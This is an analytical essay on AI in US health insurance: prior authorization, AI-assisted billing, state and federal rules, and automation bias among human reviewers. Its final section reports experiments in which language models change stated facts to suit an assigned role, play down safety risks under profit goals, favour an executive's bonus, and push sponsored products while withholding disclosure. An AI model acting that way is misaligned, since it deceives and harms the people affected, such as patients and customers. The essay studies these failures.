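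PHTI estimates that each submission costs the two sides a combined $60 to $80. Denials at Northwell fell by about 50 per 1,000 cases. If each of those denials would have led to one more submission, the software saved $3,000 to $4,000 per 1,000 cases, or $3 to $4 per case. A tool that costs more than that would need other benefits to justify its price, such as less work on routine requests or earlier treatment.

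Agreeing on criteria is the hard part. Federal rules are making many plans exchange data electronically, but each plan can still have its own definition of medical necessity. PHTI's participants wanted insurers to publish their policies in a form that software can read, and to explain what a doctor should do after a denial. These changes would help with missing paperwork and misunderstandings, but not much when a doctor wants an unusual cancer drug and the insurer's doctor disagrees.

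Published criteria would also make it easier for software to tell doctors what to write. If a plan covered a scan only after six weeks of exercises, a tool could remind the doctor to record the exercises, or encourage the doctor to exaggerate them. Insurers would need to check some records afterwards. Participants also suggested letting doctors accept lower prices in return for skipping advance review. Neither side would then have much need for software, though doctors who were paid less for each service and faced no review might order more of them.

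### AI-assisted billing

Both sides are also automating billing for treatment. An AI scribe listens to an appointment and writes the notes, and coding software searches the notes for diagnoses and services to bill. American doctors bill office visits by complexity, up to Level 5, and fuller notes can justify a higher level.

PHTI cites a health system where Level 5 visits rose by 5% and Level 4 visits with established patients by 7% after it introduced a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, according to a report on one vendor's product. An academic study by UCSF followed 1,565 physicians and found a gain about a quarter as large. The 698 who adopted scribes billed for 5.8% more work, worth about $3,044 a year each, and their claim denials did not rise. Some of this money may pay for additional care, since Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked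 to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that scribe users saw half a patient more per week.

Insurers say that hospitals are billing for illnesses they barely treat. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed Blue Cross and Blue Shield hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026). One diagnosis they examined was anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth, which can raise the payment. At hospitals where this diagnosis had become much more common, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. HFMA (2026) reports that the same research put the extra inpatient and outpatient spending from AI-enabled coding at a total of $2.3 billion over three years.

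The researchers work for an analytics company that serves Blue Cross insurers, and they link the growth to AI by its timing, not by comparing hospitals that used AI coding with hospitals that didn't. Some hospitals may have been catching up on anaemia they had failed to record, since the fast-growing group started at about half the others' rate. Milder anaemia also often needs iron rather than a transfusion. But the group ended well above the others, and when one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth, fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The audit is good evidence that this system overbilled, whether or not AI was the cause.

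The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the accusation unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler care has moved out of hospitals and that coding rules have changed. It cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, but that index is based on billing categories, so more aggressive coding would raise it too. The AHA's stronger point is that insurers also profit from recording more illness. MedPAC reported in 2025 that insurers' coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, so hospitals and insurers may both be inflating their codes.

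More accurate coding can also raise costs. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* studied six health systems and concluded that their higher visit levels probably reflected fuller documentation. If so, the doctors were entitled to the extra money, but their patients did not necessarily get more care. A patient who pays 20% of the bill would pay $10 more if a visit's bill rose by $50.

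Insurers have responded by cutting payments. Many now look for "outlier" Level 4 and 5 bills and pay them one level lower, an average difference of about $50, according to Advisory Board (2026). Centene's chief executive told investors that the company was adding AI to its payment checks to keep pace with hospitals' AI. The AHA complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the medical record, then reverse them on appeal. This is the same contest as in the table, but over bills instead of requests. PHTI's participants generally favoured lowering the prices of medical services to offset the increase in coding. A general price cut would save money without arguments over individual bills, but it would also reduce payments to doctors whose coding had not changed.

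### Who gains

Small and rural providers are the most likely to lose. PHTI notes that providers without AI documentation tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent, and that broad payment cuts could reduce their income even though they never gained from AI-assisted billing. If a rural clinic were paid one level lower for 400 visits, at a difference of $50 a visit, it would lose $20,000. Rural hospitals also have fewer staff to fight denials, according to the National Rural Health Association. Even within Northwell, denials fell by 83% at the main academic site but by only 37% at the satellite centres, which had started with a slightly lower denial rate.

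Cheap letter-writing tools could narrow the gap between clinics with no appeals department and hospitals with a team of specialists, because the clinics have more to gain from a usable draft. Awan and Raza tested mid-priced models partly because independent practices could afford them. A small practice would still need someone to check the codes and send the letter.

Among patients, AI first benefits those who appeal. HealthWell Foundation (2026) cites a Commonwealth Fund survey in which more than half of people denied coverage said neither they nor their doctor had challenged the denial. Suppose AI doubled the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage from 11.5% to 23%, and plans still reversed 81% of the denials appealed. Reversals would rise from about 380,000 a year to 760,000, but nearly 3.2 million denials would still go unchallenged.

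Insurers may also adapt. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, warns in WABE's report that they "will just up the ante" with their own AI. If insurers initially denied more requests to make up for losing more appeals, patients who didn't appeal would be worse off than before the tools existed. Hospitals could protect some of those patients by having software prepare an appeal after every denial that looked wrong, so that the patient only had to agree to it.

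## Do laws and human reviewers keep insurers' AI in check?

American law generally lets insurers use AI to review treatment requests, but often requires a qualified person to make or review a refusal on medical grounds. The details depend on who insures the patient.

| Type of coverage | Rule on refusals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Decisions must reflect the individual's circumstances, and a qualified professional must review medical necessity denials | Plans need no formal process for making sure their AI complies |
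| Medicaid private plans | "An individual" with suitable expertise must decide | The federal rules don't mention AI |
| Individual policies and fully insured employer plans | State law, which in about 15 states addresses AI | Elsewhere, mostly general insurance law |
| Private employers' self-funded plans | A "full and fair" review | No federal rule on AI, and most state insurance laws don't apply |

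The Medicare Advantage rule took effect in January 2024, and CMS applied it to software like nH Predict in a memo that year. If the software predicts that the woman with the broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility, the plan may use the estimate for planning, but it can't stop paying on day 17 because of the estimate alone. It must first reassess her condition.

CMS later proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably, whether people or automated systems made the decisions. The April 2025 final rule left out this requirement, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

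### What the state laws require

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Any software the insurer uses must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. State agencies can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its accuracy.

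Arizona's simpler law requires a health care provider to independently review a request or claim before the insurer denies it, without relying solely on any other source. That rule would apply to any source, whether an AI system or a paper checklist.

Texas appears to go further. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes Texas's law as banning the use of AI to make adverse medical necessity decisions and allowing AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the same law as prohibiting automated denials "without human oversight". The second description would allow a denial that software recommends and a doctor agrees with, while the first suggests that the software should not make the recommendation at all.

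Washington's law, in force since June 2026, is more specific about the reviewer's duties. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), the reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. After a denial, the insurer must tell the patient and doctor the reviewer's credentials and specialty. Insurers must also report the percentage of their denials made with AI assistance. That figure will show how widely insurers use AI, but not how often the denials were wrong.

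Counts of states with such laws vary. KFF found nine in late April 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from a company that runs conferences for health insurers, lists 13 as of August, though some of those laws have yet to take effect. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) adds Minnesota, whose law took effect on 25 August, for a total of 14. Indiana is the 15th if the count includes laws that restrict AI only in downcoding, which means paying a bill at a lower level than the doctor claimed.

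Most of these laws prohibit insurers from relying *solely* on AI to deny care. Insurers say they already comply. At a hearing in February, a representative of Minnesota's nonprofit insurers told the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026) that a licensed provider makes their adverse decisions, as state law already required. If so, the new laws mainly prevent insurers from removing the human reviewer later. They do little about a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software.

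A second Maryland law, in force since June, focuses on results instead. RISE reports that insurers must send the state their adverse decisions every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. The law could expose a harsh policy even if people carried it out without software.

### The gap for self-insured workers

State laws do least for workers in private employers' self-funded plans, where the employer pays claims itself instead of buying insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. Two people in the same city could have insurance cards from the same company, but a state AI law would protect only the one whose employer bought a policy.

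ERISA does offer some protection by requiring employers to act in their members' interests and monitor the companies they hire. But KFF reports that regulators have not explained what a "full and fair" review means when AI is involved, and that workers have so far failed in lawsuits accusing employers of neglecting these duties. The US Labor Department had more success when it accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without individual review. That case ended in a settlement that created a fund for patients, though the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

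Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, has proposed that states get around the gap by regulating the software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. Under her plan, described in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), vendors would have to prove that their software works before selling it, a specialised state office would monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue over violations. ERISA doesn't exempt health plans from general product safety laws, so the same rules might apply to software used by self-funded plans.

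Oliva acknowledges that courts might disagree, but says the law would still cover most other plans. She counts Medicare Advantage among them, which seems optimistic, since the judge in the Lokken case held that federal Medicare law overrides most of the patients' state-law claims. The approach may also work less well for an insurer that builds its own software and never sells it.

Employers could act without waiting for a new law. In September, Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced AI rules for the state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Scanlon also wants legislators to adopt similar rules for all state-regulated plans. A private employer could write comparable terms into its contract with a claims administrator, although a small firm would have less bargaining power than a state.

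### Federal deadlines and the insurers' pledge

In January 2024 CMS finalised its Interoperability and Prior Authorization Rule. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not employer plans. Its prior authorization requirements exclude drugs.

Since January 2026, insurers covered by the rule have had to give a specific reason for each denial. Most must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, though marketplace plans are exempt from these deadlines. Insurers had to publish their first annual figures by 31 March 2026, including approval and denial rates, the share of requests approved after appeal, and average decision times. By January 2027, they must have systems that let doctors' software check what needs authorization, send the request and receive the answer.

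Like the Medicare Advantage totals, the published figures combine all services and don't show how many denials were wrong. KFF concluded in April that the figures offered only limited insight, according to Becker's *Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*.

The insurers' pledge of June 2025 had six parts, as listed in AAHKS's *CMS announces industry pledge to fix prior authorization*, from an association of hip and knee surgeons. Insurers promised to:

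- standardise electronic requests
- require authorization for fewer services by January 2026
- honour existing approvals when patients change insurers
- explain decisions and appeals more clearly
- answer most requests in real time by 2027
- have medical professionals review every clinical denial

Several of insurers' voluntary commitments on prior authorization repeat what federal rules already required of many plans, as the National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out. Earlier pledges in 2018 and 2023 fell short, according to Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025).

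The main reported result of the pledge is 11% fewer authorizations, a drop of 6.5 million. In KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026), AHIP says the figure excludes drugs but gives no breakdown by service or insurer. The figures imply a starting total of about 59 million, not much more than the 52.8 million decisions Medicare Advantage made in 2024, even though the pledge also covers other insurance. Without the breakdown, it is hard to know what the 11% measures.

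Other parts of the pledge are behind schedule or limited. Eight insurers that signed it did not join an April update on electronic requests, although one later said it would. The promise to honour existing approvals doesn't require a new insurer to treat the patient's old doctors as part of its network. CMS's head, Mehmet Oz, promised public dashboards to track progress, but KFF Health News found none a year later. In July a House committee unanimously approved a bill that, unlike the pledge, the government could enforce if it became law. It would require Medicare Advantage plans to report which services need authorization and how often they deny it.

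### The attempt to override state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget law. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't override state law by itself, as the National Health Law Program notes, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general consumer protections.

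The department's first case, and its only one by July, was against Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, the department joined on 24 April, and a court paused enforcement three days later. In May Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one. Manatt Health reports that the new version largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Those organisations include health plans, so patients lost most of the protection the broad law would have given them against insurers. But Colorado also passed a separate law on insurers' AI, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires a qualified professional to review medical necessity denials.

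A bipartisan draft bill released in June, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws on how companies *develop* AI models. It explicitly exempts laws on how organisations *use* AI, so most state laws on insurers' reviews would probably stay in force. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would also override state AI laws. Neither draft has become law, and in November Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that there was still no comprehensive federal framework.

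In *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*, Tahir and Sausser (2026) report that Florida's Republican governor and Maryland's Democratic-led government both want limits, which puts them at odds with Trump. By the end of July, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, though most of those laws weren't about insurance.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Nearly all these rules depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. The most useful experiments on this come from diagnosis, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known correct one.

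Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans and put each into a standard category of cancer risk. They saw suggestions that they believed came from AI. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the remaining 40.

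| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. No group read the scans without suggestions, so some of those mistakes might have happened anyway.

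In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

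Some of the clinicians also saw an image highlighting what the model had relied on. With the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between them and the clinicians who saw no image could easily have been chance. This is a problem for laws that rely on transparency, because an explanation doesn't help reviewers much if they can't recognise when it is bad.

People can also trust software too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 180 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

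If software wrongly recommended denying 20 requests, reviewers who performed like the very experienced mammogram readers would catch about nine, and those who performed like the least experienced would catch four. These numbers are only illustrative, because insurance reviewers compare a file with written criteria instead of interpreting a scan. Having those criteria could help them do better than the mammogram readers. They could also do worse, because their employer may save money when they agree with a denial, a pressure the doctors in the experiments didn't face.

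### A signature without a proper review

Suppose a doctor at an insurer has to decide 50 cases in an eight-hour day, or one about every ten minutes. If a file has 200 pages, the doctor has less than three seconds to read each page, even if they spend no time thinking or writing, so they will almost inevitably rely on a summary. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per PxDx claim was far shorter, but a reviewer can spend several minutes on a case and still know only what the software selected.

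Quotas add to the problem. If managers measure how many cases a reviewer closes, time spent calling a patient's doctor about a missing test result counts against the reviewer. A target tied to the software's prediction, like the one STAT reported at naviHealth, would more directly discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. Shorter legal deadlines help waiting patients but can increase the time pressure on reviewers unless the insurer hires more staff or has fewer requests to review.

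In all these cases, a licensed doctor made the decision, so a regulator who checks only for a signature will find nothing wrong. Computer logs would be better evidence because they could show how long the doctor had the file open, whether they opened the original notes, and how often they overruled the software. A reviewer who never disagreed in 5,000 cases would deserve a closer look, although the software might have been right.

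### When a public payer can't explain a cut

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care its Medicaid programme would give people with disabilities. Previously, nurses had assessed each person and used their judgement to decide the hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to put people into groups with a set number of hours, and the nurses could not change the result.

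Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, received 56 hours of care a week until the algorithm cut this to 32. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of several patients. During the litigation, the software was found not to account properly for cerebral palsy, an error that had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. A separate error involved diabetes. The patients could not have found these mistakes from the letters announcing their cuts.

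In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the system in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The next year, a trial judge ruled the system invalid because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The victory was narrow, since a state could comply by giving proper notice and then adopting the same algorithm.

A federal court in Idaho set a more demanding standard in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2016, the judge held that the formula the state used to set budgets for disabled people produced arbitrary results, and that using it violated their constitutional right to due process. Due process requires a government that reduces someone's benefits to give reasons the person can understand and a fair chance to challenge them. A printout of the new number of hours doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does an explanation from a nurse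 who can't say how the software calculated it.

These constitutional protections generally bind governments, not private companies. When a private insurer denies coverage, the patient usually has to rely on the insurance contract, a statute or the appeals process, even if the insurer's software is equally hard to explain.

### How Europe treats similar decisions

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public bodies use them to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, including health care. Arkansas's algorithm would almost certainly have counted as high-risk. The category also includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for health and life insurance. It doesn't clearly include private insurers' software for deciding whether to pay for treatment, the use that has caused the most controversy in the United States.

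High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and the Act says the people overseeing them should be aware of automation bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

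Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions authorised by law, but these exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data. When the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

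The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as in American state laws, but the EU's highest court has interpreted it more strictly. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a credit agency argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer might not escape Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the software recommended. In 2025 the court also ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision.

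### Stronger checks than a signature

Reviewers could decide difficult cases without seeing the software's recommendation. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary. This directly addresses automation bias, but reviews would take longer. If the extra time added $50 to each of Medicare Advantage's 4.1 million denials in 2024, it would cost about $205 million a year, or around $6 per member. The total would be higher because reviewers would also spend longer on requests they approved.

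Even without seeing a recommendation, the reviewer would know from receiving the case that the software had not approved it. The insurer could prevent this by mixing in some cases that the software would have approved. Those patients should keep their approval whatever the reviewer concluded, so that the test would not create new denials.

Random audits by outside doctors would measure wrongful denials rather than try to prevent them. The auditors would have to examine denials that nobody appealed, as the Inspector General did in 2022. A sample of 400 denials from one insurer would be enough to estimate a 13% error rate to within about three percentage points. An audit comes too late for a patient who has already gone without care, unless the insurer must also reopen similar cases.

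Regulators could then publish each insurer's error rate. This would be much more informative than the denial rates that insurers publish now, and employers could use it when choosing an administrator. But a worker offered only one plan can't do much with the information, and an insurer that gets unusually difficult requests may look worse than it is.

Penalties for reversed denials would give insurers a financial reason to be careful, but they might have to be very large. In the nursing-facility figures, insurers reversed about 17% of all denials. If a wrongful denial has the same chance of reversal and saves the insurer $16,000 when it stands, issuing it saves about $13,300 on average. A fine charged only on reversals would have to exceed about $78,000 to remove that gain. The fine could be lower if the insurer had to pay for other care instead, or if patients with strong cases appealed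 more often.

Such a fine would also give insurers a reason to reject appeals they now accept. Penalizing errors found by outside auditors would be safer. If an audit found that 13% of an insurer's 10,000 denials were wrong, the regulator could charge the insurer for an estimated 1,300 wrongful denials, including those that nobody appealed. Each charge would then need to be only slightly more than the $16,000 saved. To allow for sampling error, the regulator could use the lower end of the estimate, about 970 denials, and set the charge per denial somewhat higher. The regulator would not have to prove whether a doctor or the software made each mistake.

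## What would it mean for an AI to be aligned with the patient and not its deployer?

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same case in three separate sessions. A 14-year-old boy had always been shorter than about nine in ten boys his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a test that stimulates its release. That is low by the usual American standard, where normal is above 10, but normal in many other countries, where the cutoff is 7. His bones were as mature as a typical 15-year-old's, and doctors had found no cause for his height.

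In one session, the researchers told GPT-4 to write to the boy's insurer as a hormone specialist and request approval for growth hormone. It wrote that, given his bone age, the time left for treatment was shrinking, and that current guidelines supported the request. In another session, they told it to answer the doctor as the insurer's representative. It wrote that the same bone age suggested normal growth potential, that a peak of 8 did not usually indicate a deficiency, and that the insurer could not approve the treatment.

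Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) presents this as a change in the AI's moral and clinical judgement, but one demonstration is too little evidence for that claim. The specialist's prompt told GPT-4 to seek approval. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open, and GPT-4 presumably wrote what an insurer would want. The researchers published a single letter for each role, so the example doesn't show how often GPT-4 would refuse, or what it would recommend without a role.

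The letters show that a role can change stated facts as well as recommendations. In the third session, GPT-4 wrote as the boy's parents, with instructions to discourage him from treatment. It told him his hormone levels were normal, though by the American standard they were not. A patient who argues with a recommendation may still never discover that one of the facts behind it was wrong.

Isaac Kohane, one of the researchers, has warned that a 3% fall in authorization rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars. This is plausible, since 3% of a year's approvals in Medicare Advantage alone is about 1.5 million requests, which would be worth $1.5 billion if the average treatment cost $1,000.

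An AI system is aligned with the patient if it serves the interests of the person whose care is at stake, even when its deployer's interests differ. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and sets its instructions, which in medicine is often an insurer, hospital or vendor.

### When the deployer has money at stake

Newer experiments give the deployer a clear financial interest and count the results over thousands of runs. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review documents from a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document described a possible safety problem and included a company expert's reassuring explanation. Some prompts named profit as the model's primary objective and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks.

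With the profit objective, the models recommended telling the board about the problem in 60.5% of runs, down from 74.4%. They accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and rated the same problem as less severe. The drop in warnings to the board is clearer than the change in severity ratings, which is hard to interpret because So didn't ask the models to separate danger to people from damage to the business.

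In a follow-up with four models, even a mild instruction to use "sound business judgment" increased how often they dismissed risks by 7.2 points, about as much as an instruction to maximise profit. An instruction to put safety first had no measurable effect. An insurer could therefore bias its software with an instruction that nobody at the company meant as pressure to refuse care.

So also tested five other industries, and healthcare showed the smallest shift. Dismissals rose from 52.5% to 58.3%, but with about 120 runs in each condition, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 18. It therefore neither confirms nor rules out a serious effect in medicine.

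Whom an AI reports to may also affect its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending. Two sentences in the prompt determined whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. When profits were about to fall just short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget in question, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. That difference could be due to chance, though the evidence was stronger when the researchers combined the board and auditor groups. The models showed no such pattern for spending that could not affect the bonus.

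In a follow-up, the models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The extra cuts were 12.2% when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2% when it went to the other executive. General warnings about the conflict of interest did not eliminate the effect. A medical reviewer's software could be in a similar position if it reported to a manager with a target for the length of nursing-facility stays.

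The models differed greatly, and the differences were not consistent across the two experiments. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted the most in the profit experiment, by about 21 points, but showed no significant effect in the bonus experiment. Anthropic's small Claude models resisted in both. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist in another. In a small preliminary test by So, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it was allowed to reason for longer. Both experiments used models that are well behind today's best.

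Advertising creates a third kind of conflict. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models that they worked for a travel site sponsored by certain airlines, and encouraged them to favour those airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

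The models rarely lied about the flights, but they left out information. When they mentioned a sponsored flight the customer hadn't asked for, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. The model least willing to push the expensive flight was also among the worst at disclosing sponsorship, so a test of only one of these behaviors would have missed the other.

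Customers can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and found that sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. A patient can try this with a chatbot, but not with the software an insurer uses to review her file, because she can't write its prompt.

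People act on such steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or an AI, and persuasion by the AI nearly tripled how often they picked a sponsored one. There is much less evidence from medicine. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two relevant studies of consumer health tools, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The studies of flights and books show that commercial steering can work, but they can't show how large the effect would be when an insurer's model reads a medical record.

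### Whom the developers' rules protect

Companies that make AI models publish rules on how the models should treat the organisations and people who use them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A developer here is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model, so it is often the deployer. A developer's instructions rank above a user's. OpenAI's hard rules rank above both and are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make a bomb. When instructions conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

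Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar order. It calls the deployer the "operator" and says Claude should trust operators within limits, somewhat as an employee trusts an employer. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests, for example by having it deceive them in harmful ways.

These rules protect the woman with the broken hip when she asks her health plan's chatbot whether the plan covers a nursing facility, because she is the user. When the plan reviews her doctor's request, the user is the plan's nurse, and the woman appears only in the documents. A rule against deceiving users would protect the nurse from a false summary, which would help the woman indirectly. But if the plan told the software to list only reasons for refusal, and the nurse knew this, nobody would be deceiving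 the nurse.

Both companies also want their models to avoid harming other people, and Anthropic asks Claude to be considerate towards people it doesn't act for. These rules clearly forbid helping someone build a bomb, but it is harder to say whether a payer's lawful refusal to cover treatment counts as harm, since the patient can appeal and the money may pay for someone else's treatment.

Even when no insurer is involved, the person using the AI may not be the patient. In the experiment in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a caregiver talks to the AI and may state a preference for the best treatment or for an inferior one. Similarly, a son who dreads having his mother at home could press a chatbot to recommend a nursing facility, and a chatbot that tries to satisfy its user would serve him rather than his mother.

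### What loyalty would require

Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed the term "AI loyalty" in 2020. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, discloses any that remain and puts its users' interests first. This resembles the duty of a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, who is legally required to act for another person's benefit. Because the definition refers to users, it would have to be extended to cover a patient who never uses the system.

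The law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. The same problem arises with an insurer's AI, because the insurer can't put both its shareholders and the patient first when a $16,000 nursing-facility stay is in dispute. But it can still owe the patient minimum duties, such as honesty, that shareholders' interests don't override.

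Fiduciary duty also doesn't always mean taking one patient's side. ERISA's duty to act in members' interests, for example, covers all members, not only the one making a request. In *Varity v. Howe* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that trust law requires a trustee to preserve money for future claims and treat beneficiaries impartially. An AI system that met this standard would refuse some requests.

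### Four specifications for one request

Suppose the woman's hospital asks her plan to approve two weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility and attaches a nurse's note that she walked 50 feet. The hospital's full record, which the plan's software can open, also contains a therapist's note that two people had to hold her up. The plan has told the software to summarise only the attached pages. What the software should do depends on whether it serves her or the plan.

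| Specification | What the AI does with the request |
|---|---|
| Obey the deployer within the law | Summarises the nurse's note and recommends refusal |
| Advocate for this patient | Finds the therapist's note, argues for approval and plays down anything that weakens her case |
| Apply the coverage contract neutrally | Weighs both notes against the plan's criteria, and probably recommends approval |
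| Obey the deployer, with duties to the patient | Follows the plan's other instructions, but reports both notes, discloses that it works for the plan and explains how to appeal |

The case for an AI that simply obeys its deployer is that elected legislators, rather than AI companies, should decide what insurers owe their patients. A developer that built its own idea of patients' interests into a popular model could change coverage for millions of people who never voted on it. Obedience also makes it clear that the insurer is responsible.

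But the law leaves gaps, especially in employers' self-funded plans, and a summary can be lawful and still mislead the reviewer. An AI that obeys the insurer may not even give it what it wants. Results from So suggest that a vague business objective can lead a model to play down problems its deployer would have wanted to know about. An insurer that asked its software to "control costs" could end up with coverage denials that break Medicare's rules.

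An AI advocate would find the therapist's note, but it would argue just as hard for a patient who could safely go home. If it won 100 unnecessary stays at $16,000 each, a plan with 10,000 members would lose $1.6 million, or $160 per member. Other patients in the plan may need care that the money could have bought.

The AI advocate would also have to decide what is good for the patient, and her doctor's request is an imperfect guide. Doctors and nursing facilities can earn more by providing more care, while a hospital paid a fixed amount for her operation saves money if she leaves early. If the AI argued for whatever the hospital requested, it would be serving the hospital's interests in place of its deployer's.

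Advocacy makes more sense in a tool that the patient or her family chooses, such as one that drafts appeals. Everyone then knows that the tool works for the patient, and the insurer can answer its arguments. The tool should still be honest, just as a lawyer may argue for a client but may not lie to the court.

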